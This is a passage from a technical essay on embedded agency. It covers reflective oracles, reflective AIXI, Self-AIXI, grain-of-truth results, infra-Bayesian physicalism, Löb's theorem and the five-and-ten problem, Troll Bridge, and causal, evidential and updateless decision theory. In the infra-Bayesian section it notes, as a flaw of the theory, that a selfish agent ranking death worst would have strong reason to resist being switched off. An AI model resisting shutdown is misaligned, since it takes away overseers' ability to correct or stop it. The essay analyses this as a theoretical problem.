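Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The programs can also flip coins. Every question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", and the oracle must obey two rules:

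$$P(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad P(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}.$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Random answers prevent the usual contradiction. Let L be a program that queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, L would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer "no" and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "yes" and q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, because L then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow a random answer.

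Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that a logical inductor can find its prices. The oracle's random answers smooth out the sudden jump at p, and continuous trading strategies played the same role in the proof about prices.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

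$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}.$$

This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it exceeds 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". Suppose action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15, and each dollar is worth 0.01. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.475, the oracle answers "no", and the agent takes action 0.

Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, with heads as action 1 and a win worth 1. If the second player shows heads with probability h, the first player's E outputs 1 with probability h. If the first shows heads with probability g, the second player's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − g. So the first player shows heads if h is above 1/2, and the second shows heads if g is below 1/2. The only consistent solution is g = h = 1/2. Neither player simulates the other, so there is no endless loop.

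Half and half is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. Classical game theory needs a separate list of the players, but here the program that describes the world includes opponents in the same way as any other object.

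### An agent on its own list

The agents in these examples know which program describes their world. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor combined reflective oracles with AIXI's method of learning. Their agent, reflective AIXI, works roughly like this:

1. It lists every program that can flip coins and consult the oracle. Each is a possible environment.
2. Some of these programs run forever without an output, and the oracle fills the gap. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then has to answer as though the probability of 1 were some fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5, and the probability of 0 were the rest.
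3. To find this number, the agent asks whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range, and the agent never has to run the program.
4. With these probabilities it can calculate a weighted average of all the environments, to any precision, and find the best action.

The procedure only flips coins, calculates and consults the oracle, so the agent is itself a program of the kind listed in step 1. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain this agent, or several like it. AIXI fails here because its calculation is harder than any program on its list. Joint AIXI's predictor had no guarantee when something outside its hypothesis class produced the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider that problem solved for reflective AIXI, because its actions come from a process inside its hypothesis class.

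Step 2 removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. The agent can still consider worlds in which it enters an inescapable state with no reward, and they proved that this possibility affects its choices in the same way as the missing probability.

The original existence proof gave no way to construct an oracle, and it wasn't clear that a formula of arithmetic could even define one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate its answers. Wyeth and Hutter think researchers have underrated this result. It gives reflective AIXI an algorithm that returns its current best guess whenever it is stopped. No one has shown this for AIXI with its original definition of long-run value.

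### Learning about rivals

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly. If each player initially assigns some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, they learn to predict each other and eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this initial probability a grain of truth. It is difficult to guarantee because the set of strategies the players have beliefs about must also contain their best responses to those beliefs.

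A small set of strategies can contain the best responses to beliefs about which of them the other player is using. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose every strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. A player who is fairly sure that the other will first defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set. But players who can imagine only these strategies can't learn much. The set of all strategies would contain every best response, but it is too large for a prior to give each strategy positive probability.

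Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle solve the grain of truth problem. This set includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the whole set. In a repeated game whose rules they know, Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. If they play matching pennies and care little about future rounds, they eventually choose heads about half the time, although no rule in the theory requires them to randomise.

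The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know the game. Leike also concluded in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent with this hypothesis class keeps its grain of truth even when its environment contains Bayesian agents of equal power. But Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

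In an unknown game, the players may not know at first that other players exist. A player that always takes the best action according to its current beliefs may never try the experiments that would correct them. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They prove that in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given margin of the best possible response approaches 1. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

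Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. In 1997 and 2005 John Nachbar proved that, in many games, no set of strategies could meet four natural conditions at once. One condition requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the randomised strategy is reasonably likely to take. The oracle's set does not meet this condition. It contains a strategy that, on turn t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on the list would do and does something else, so no deterministic strategy in the set can follow it forever.

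Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument in 2001. If every payoff in matching pennies changes by a small random amount, a player will almost never find heads and tails exactly equally good. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set has only countably many strategies and games, so it can't include arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also make the values of heads and tails exactly equal, because it has freedom in how it answers questions about programs that never stop.

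All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Some reflective oracles lead both robots to keep left, and others lead both to keep right. If the robots use different oracles, they may predict each other's choices wrongly and collide. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

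### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans as if it will always make the best available choice later. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant in 2023, called Self-AIXI, that is uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture of hypotheses, ξ, about its environment and another, ζ, about how it behaves. After a history h, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(h,a),$$

where V is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and its later actions follow ζ.

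Say the robot can enter either a room where it is sure to earn 6 points or one where it will have to choose between 10 points and none. AIXI values the second room at 10. If Self-AIXI expects to take the 10 points only half the time, it values that room at 5 and enters the first. But if it ever ends up in the second room, it will take the 10 points and learn to expect that choice more often. Self-AIXI predicts its future choices instead of searching through all of them, much as people make plans without knowing exactly what they will do at each step.

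Catt and colleagues' results suggest that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but they assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among those it considered, and gave no example of a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such a set. The convergence argument also needs a technical condition on what Self-AIXI does after histories its own policy would not produce, and nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition.

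Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so learning what it will do gives it no information about the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Each of its agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions and percepts together. The agent can then use its own behaviour as evidence about other agents, and their behaviour as evidence about itself.

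The Solomonoff prior gives such an agent a reason to expect others like itself. Suppose its program is 1,000 bits long and specifying "the other robot runs this program too" takes 20 bits. The agent's prior probability that the other robot is a copy is then about one in a million. If the two programs were independent, the probability would be about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an agent that recognises the similarity cooperates, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

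*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles for its hypothesis class. It proves that agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. This is weaker than an equilibrium based on how similar the agents actually are.

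| Agent | What it predicts | What it assumes | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, given its actions | Its world is computable with the same oracle | Its own policy belongs to the set it considers, and a Thompson-sampling version approaches best responses |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own later actions, separately | Its policy is on its list and independent of the environment | A suitable list exists, but convergence to AIXI needs a further condition |
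| Embedded universal agent | Percepts and its own actions, together | The universe that contains it is on its list | A suitable list exists, and several such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium |

### The oracle leaves the size problem alone

All three agents consider every program and can ask about programs without running them. They avoid the contradictions of self-reference, but none is smaller than AIXI in any useful sense. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine their agent inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and these rules consult the oracle. The agent fits into this world because the world's physics is as powerful as the agent.

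Nobody has found a reflective oracle in nature. A real robot could only approximate one, and would have to act without knowing how far its current guesses were from the right answers. Wyeth and Hutter admire reflective AIXI but call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. They add that it is unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. A better computer has no obvious value to an agent that already computes without limit.

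### Scoring an agent from the inside

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes further than Orseau and Ring's earlier models of agents. In its most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The designer must choose which bits to put there, and the world's rules compute everything that follows. Thinking can therefore take time and produce heat, as it does in Soares's game with the box of prizes.

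Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Soares objects that the model requires a probability distribution that already contains the designer's beliefs about the world. A theory of induction should explain where those beliefs come from.

Soares's own approach is to state the problem before trying to solve it. Solomonoff's problem is to find the predictor A with the highest value of

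$$\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A),$$

where M is a possible environment, ⟨M⟩ is its length in bits, and S is the total score of A's predictions there. Each part of the formula raises a new question if the predictor is inside its environment.

- **Which environments should count?** Most programs don't contain the predictor, so it would be strange to test it on them. But nobody has a precise account of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set should also include the real world, and physics has surprised people before.
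- **What should the score measure?** An agent inside the world can build better sensors, or make the world easier to predict. A robot that shut itself in a dark cupboard would predict its camera's pictures perfectly.
- **How should simplicity affect the weights?** Program length is a natural measure for computer programs, but it may not be for all the ways reality could be.

Soares does not answer these questions, and expects any exact answer to be uncomputable. He wants a standard for judging practical programs, like the one Solomonoff's formula provides for ordinary prediction.

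### From particles to pixels

Even with a complete physical description of the flat, the robot could not predict what it is about to see unless it also knew which particles make up its camera and how their states become pixels. Bensinger calls a claim about this connection a bridge hypothesis. Solomonoff's programs contain such bridges implicitly. In a program that simulates the whole room, the bridge is the part that reads the signal in the camera's cable.

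Bensinger admits in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that these hypotheses are awkward. Designers may penalise complexity too heavily in the bridge and too lightly in the physics, or the other way round. A bridge that works for one kind of hardware may also fail when the agent expands onto another. In a purely physical world, an agent with complete knowledge might seem not to need bridge hypotheses.

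Bensinger doubts that an agent can do without a connection between its perceptions and its beliefs. It needs both beliefs and perceptions that cause it to revise them, and without the connection it would collect data and never use it. The agent can accept that its perceptions are physical events and still need separate ways to represent them, just as people use both chemistry and physics to describe the same substances.

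In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel are more troubled by the length of bridges, which they think may take more bits to write down than the laws of physics. In defense of Solomonoff induction, a 1,000-bit bridge adds at most about 1,000 bits to a predictor's loss. But an agent that has to learn by acting can lose far more. For example, if an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right ten-digit password, it will need an average of five billion tries to find the password, even though the password takes only about 33 bits to write down.

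Another of their complaints is that if someone threw a towel over the robot's camera, an agent like AIXI would be quite unsure what happens to the world under the towel. "Every pixel is black" is a very short condition, so a program about pixels can easily include a rule that everything changes once it is met. Described in terms of particles, covering the camera is a complicated event with no special importance, and a theory in which it changed the laws of physics would be absurdly contrived. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining how the agent came to exist.

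### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel proposed their alternative in 2021. In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then estimates which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if the physical state of the world depends on the program's output.

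Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp may or may not be connected to it.

| | Lamp is red | Lamp is green |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Whatever the output, the lamp is red at least 30% of the time and green at least 10% of the time. This shared 40% could occur even if nothing ran the program. The other 60% depends on the output. In general, if d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows, then

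$$P(\text{the world is not running the program})\le 1-d,$$

which here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The theory needs infra-Bayesian sets of probabilities to leave the outputs open. If a hypothesis already fixes a program's output, the program counts as running everywhere.

The agent can find itself by working out where the world is running the agent's own source code, and on which inputs, so it doesn't need a separate rule that connects the physical world to its observations. Its goals can be about computations too. A diamond maximiser would start from some theory of physics that defines diamond, and ask whether the world is running the computations that describe a history with plenty of diamond. The goal still has a meaning if the agent later adopts a different theory of physics, which is Kosoy and Appel's answer to ontological crises.

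But the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, not that one isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more programs. The agent can therefore never prefer that fewer computations take place, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, an agent that cares only about its own experience must rank death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome more copies of itself.

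This is a serious problem, since people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may need changing, or that an agent may never be able to be certain that death is final. They also consider accepting the principle, and think the resulting behaviour might usually be close to what people want, but a selfish agent that ranks death last has a strong reason to resist being switched off.

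Kosoy and Appel prove that the theory agrees with the usual calculation in the special case where there is a clean boundary between agent and environment. For simplicity, their 2021 account covers only finite sets. They do not prove that their agent learns faster than one that uses bridges. The theory accommodates a small agent better than reflective oracles do, because the agent can be unsure what programs output and its hypotheses needn't describe everything. But Kosoy and Appel don't explain how a small agent could do the calculations. To show that highly intelligent physicalist agents exist, they suggest one that searches for its policy by brute force.

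### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from the agent's size. Their agent is a finite machine that its environment simulates. The environment must be able to run any algorithm, and every part of it must change by the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts. Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, meets both conditions. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

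An agent in this grid would be a patch of cells that receives inputs and produces outputs at its edges. If m of those cells store its internal state, it has at most 2ᵐ internal states, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. A larger patch can do more, but the world has more capacity than any patch in it.

Researchers who study continual learning call this the big world hypothesis. An agent in a world much larger than itself may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, and may do better by continually adapting. Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's ability to adapt by what they call its interactivity,

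$$I=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, with or without access to its past ones.

Interactivity is an imperfect measure of adaptation, as the example of a robot that observes only its own moves shows. If the robot always turns left, its next thousand moves are easy to describe even without the past, so its interactivity is close to zero. If it moves at random, its interactivity is also close to zero, because knowing the past doesn't help describe its next moves. If it repeats a random-looking sequence of a thousand left and right turns, its interactivity is about 1,000 bits, because the past contains the whole sequence. In this last case the robot has a good memory but isn't adapting to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptation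 as a speculative thesis.

They prove that an agent's capacity limits its maximum interactivity. They then replace K, which is uncomputable in general, with prediction errors. An agent's score is now the error it would make with a frozen predictor minus the error it makes while its predictor keeps learning. An agent that maximises this score does worse if it stops learning.

In their experiment, the agent saw only its own actions and had to keep producing patterns that it could learn but had not yet learned. Networks with only linear layers did this by producing a slowly changing wave, and deeper linear networks did better. Networks with ReLU units, a common type of nonlinearity, soon produced actions with no predictable structure, and their scores collapsed.

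The theorem about continual learning follows almost directly from how the score works. Once the predictor stops changing, the frozen and learning versions make the same errors, so the difference between their errors is zero. A cleaning robot has a different goal and might lose nothing if it stopped learning once its routes were good enough. But its memory would be limited whatever its goal, so it would still have to work with an incomplete model of the flat.

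## How can an agent reason about its own choices and its own reasoning?

An agent that appears in its own model of the world may be able to work out its action before taking it. This makes choosing difficult, because to compare two actions the agent has to ask what would happen if it took each one. If it can prove which one it will take, it has to evaluate the other by reasoning from a premise it knows is false.

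### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the cleaning robot can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice, known as the five-and-ten problem, to test decision-making methods, because the robot knows everything about the situation except what it will do.

Let A be the note the robot takes and U the money it ends up with. The usual method compares the expected payoffs conditional on each action. For the $10 note, this is

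$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid A=10]=\sum_u u\cdot\frac{P(U=u\text{ and }A=10)}{P(A=10)}.$$

A logically omniscient robot that knows its own program is certain which note it will take. If the program takes the $5, then P(A = 10) is 0, every fraction in the sum is 0/0, and the robot has nothing to compare. A robot with limited time to think may not know its action yet, but faces the same problem once it works out what its program does.

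An agent can avoid dividing by zero by using proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a world of two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A:  search for a proof, for some x and y, of
        "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
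```

The arrow means "if … then" in the logician's sense, so the statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The world U pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though no such proof seems possible.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, let ⊢ mean "proves", and let □P be the sentence "PA can prove P". Then

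$$\text{if }\;\mathrm{PA}\vdash(\Box P\to P),\;\text{ then }\;\mathrm{PA}\vdash P.$$

PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P. Levine points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is "0 = 1", that conditional amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA can prove its own consistency only if it can also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Then PA can also prove that S is provable, and the two together give P. Thus if S is provable, so is P, and PA can prove this implication. We assumed that PA can prove "if P is provable, then P", so it can prove "if S is provable, then P". This is equivalent to S, so S is provable, and therefore P is too.

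To apply the theorem to the robot, let P be "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search finds a proof that the $5 is better, and the agent returns 5.
2. If the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10, so "A() = 10" is false. An "if … then" statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
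4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. These steps use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out, and PA ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

PA has not proved anything false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the agent doesn't take the $10. The mistake is to treat this statement as an answer to the question of what the $10 would have brought. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help, since a longer search makes the agent more likely to find it. (A real search has to stop somewhere, so a rigorous version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine lists the exact limit as an open problem.)

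The agent's program is also biased towards the $5, because it checks for a proof that the $5 is better and takes the $10 only by default. An agent that tried short proofs first and accepted a proof in favour of either note would take the $10, because the genuine proof that the $10 is better is very short in a world this simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. The spurious proof may then be shorter, because it can skip the calculation that the genuine proof has to follow.

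### Keeping the agent from predicting itself

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov had already found a fix. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action, a rule Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 leads to $0. It can also prove, from the world's code alone, that taking the $10 leads to $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA would prove that it doesn't. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, there is no such proof and the agent takes the $10.

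The rule works even though it is never triggered, but the agent needs a halting oracle to be sure that no proof of any length exists. The agent also needs a proof of what each action leads to. Slepnev had no good account of games between players with different payoffs, where such proofs may not exist.

Another design doesn't need a separate rule. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If PA proved that this agent would not take some action, it could also prove that the action led to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would then take an action it had proved it wouldn't take. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) showed.

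This reasoning works only when the agent is assessing its own options. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies the same method to a program that always returns "low", in a world where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The method may lead to the conclusion that "medium" would have been best, because it can prove that the program never returns it.

An agent can also avoid the problem by not comparing its options. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers a satisficer, which takes any action that it can prove is good enough. If the robot needs at least $7, it takes the $10 once it proves that this is enough. A spurious proof can't lead it to take the $5, since "if I take the $5, I get at least $7" would then be false. But if the robot starts with a default action and switches only when it finds something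 better, it has to work out what the default would have brought, and spurious proofs are possible again.

### Uncertainty and experiments

Real hardware sometimes fails, so a real robot can never be quite certain what it will do. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the resulting estimates may still be bad. Suppose the robot always takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits. If a cosmic ray did make it take the $10, it would probably drop the note and drive into a wall. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 might be only $1, so it takes the $5. The estimate is correct for the rare occasions when the robot takes the $10, but its circuits are scrambled on those occasions, so they are the wrong ones to consider when deciding what to do.

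Logical uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty either. A logical inductor can estimate the value of the $10 from bets that are void unless the robot takes it. If a rich trader bets that the $10 will bring nothing, the robot takes the $5, the bet is void, and the trader keeps its money and can repeat the bet the next day. Traders who know better can't profit from the mistake, because their bets are void too.

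The robot could get real evidence by occasionally acting at random. If it takes each note at least 1% of the time, it will soon learn that the $10 note is worth $10. It mustn't be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. This solves the five-and-ten problem, though the robot will still sometimes take the $5 note. Random action is far more harmful when one of the options is to drive off a cliff, because the robot will eventually try it.

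Experiments can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard and an interviewer who can read the candidate's program. A purely random theft may not hurt the candidate's chances, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off. But a candidate who learned from such thefts that stealing is worthwhile, and began to steal on purpose, would not get the job.

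### Troll Bridge

A puzzle called *Troll Bridge*, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that Löb's theorem can defeat the chicken rule as well. An agent gains 10 points by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. A bad reason here means that the agent gave crossing a probability of 0 and crossed only because the chicken rule required it.

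Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and crosses anyway. It was certain that crossing was worse than staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent loses 10 points. This shows that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent doesn't cross.

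The agent can't be sure that its own logic is consistent, so some caution is reasonable. But it should weigh a small risk of losing 10 points against a likely gain of 10. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

Random experiments don't help if the troll also punishes those. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for years, then find the proof and never cross again. A simple learning agent that knows no logic can do better, because if it starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses, gets its 10 points, and keeps crossing.

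One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses only if it can prove crossing is a good idea would show, by crossing, that its logic was inconsistent. The author replied that a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it, without working out where it leads, may be missing a good move.

The puzzle is contrived, and *Troll Bridge* concedes that it may be too hard. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) adds that an agent whose logical reasoning is a little loose may escape the proof by luck. But researchers can't drop the chicken rule, because the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent are much more common than trolls.

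### If the program returned something else

An agent could instead accept that it knows its own action, and reason about a world in which its program returns something else. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so the agent would be asking what follows from a mathematical falsehood. Ordinary logic can't supply a useful answer, called a logical counterfactual, because it lets everything follow from a falsehood.

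One suggestion is to compare the lengths of proofs. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" would count as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that the robot won't take the $10. Slepnev objected that proof lengths depend on arbitrary details of the formal system, so someone could change the verdict by making certain proofs longer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a deeper objection. Suppose that pulling a lever pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't, and that leaving it alone pays $5. The robot pulls the lever only if PA proves that this will pay $10. If the robot pulled it, PA could also prove that it did, and therefore that the lever pays $10 and PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA would then be inconsistent. This argument gives a short proof that pulling the lever pays nothing, and PA can't prove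 that the robot won't pull it. By the proof-length test, then, pulling the lever would pay nothing. But PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so pulling it would pay $10.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a rule for agents that have probabilities over whole universes. When an agent considers an action to which it gives probability 0, it infers that it is in a different universe from the one it believed in. The rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the agent's prior. The robot will value the $10 note correctly only if, in most of the other universes it considers likely, taking a $10 note brings $10.

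The problem seems easier from the outside, where we can replace the robot with one that takes the $10 and see what it gets. Demski and Garrabrant argue that doing this already divides the world into a robot and a gap for the robot to fill (the kind of division that Garrabrant later formalised as Cartesian frames), and that the robot can't observe this division from the inside. They don't expect intelligent machines to refuse $10 notes. People easily choose the larger note, so there must be some sound way to do it, but nobody can yet say exactly what it is.

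### Playing against a copy

When the world contains a copy of the agent, people disagree even about the right answer. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the robot plays one round against another robot that runs exactly the same program in exactly the same situation. The first robot's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Robot defects** | 3 | 1 |

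Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academic philosophers, evaluates an action only by the effects it causes. The robot can't influence the copy's move, so it treats the probability p that the copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both robots defect and get 1 each.

Evidential decision theory uses the conditional expectations from the start of this section. Whichever move the robot makes is conclusive evidence that the copy makes the same one, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the copy is imperfect and makes the same move with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 3/4.

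Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also recommends cooperation, but because the robot is choosing what its program returns, and the same program determines both moves. Slepnev's 2011 model applies this idea to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in another only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind. The program for this world runs the agent's program, A(), once to fill the boxes and again to pay the agent, and both runs must return the same thing. The agent takes only the second box and gets the $1,000,000.

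| Theory | What "my decision" covers | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | This robot's action and its physical effects | Everything the action doesn't cause, including the copy's move |
| Evidential | Everything for which the action is evidence | Only what the action gives no evidence about |
| Updateless | The program's response to every possible observation, wherever anything runs or predicts it | Whatever doesn't depend on the program |

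The evidential approach counts too many things as reasons to act, including some that the agent's choice doesn't affect. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. When the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one. On average, this agent loses $100.2 million, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

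An agent that uses causal decision theory refuses to pay here, but it gives in to a different blackmailer. This one plants a virus only if it predicts that the agent will pay. The virus will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. Once the virus is there, paying is cheaper, so the causal agent pays, and the blackmailer can foresee this. The updateless agent chooses a policy, meaning a response to every observation it might make. Its policy is to refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't plant the virus.

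A causal agent wouldn't fix this by rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein show that it would change its program to cooperate with copies made tomorrow, because the change will cause those copies to cooperate, but not to cooperate with a copy made yesterday.

Many decision theorists nevertheless think that defecting against a copy is rational, since each robot does better by defecting whatever the other one does. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee report, describes a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares as wrong and unpopular with academic philosophers. Part of the disagreement is about what the theories are for. Before anyone makes the copy, even causal decision theory recommends building a robot that will cooperate. Updateless choice is therefore easier to defend as advice to a designer than as advice to someone who already has the blackmailer's virus on their computer.

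The updateless line is also hard to draw. The robot must recognise its own program written in another programming language, and know how much a program that usually imitates it depends on its choice. The essay *notes on can you control the past* adds that a person includes more than the algorithm a predictor examined, and that the algorithm, rather than the person who follows it, controls the prediction.

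Random experiments give the wrong answer here too. Suppose the robot plays repeatedly against a program that predicts its usual move but can't foresee its experiments. As long as the robot usually cooperates, the program cooperates too, so the robot gets 2 in an ordinary round and 3 when it defects at random. It concludes that defecting gets it more and makes that its usual move. The program then predicts defection and defects as well, so both get 1.

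Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble with the $10 note, can also help programs cooperate without recognising each other as copies. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, both FairBots find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. PA can verify this, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate. Levine reports that researchers have checked results of this kind by computer. The proof about the $10 note has the same structure, and in both cases the agent's search for a proof helps to make the statement true.

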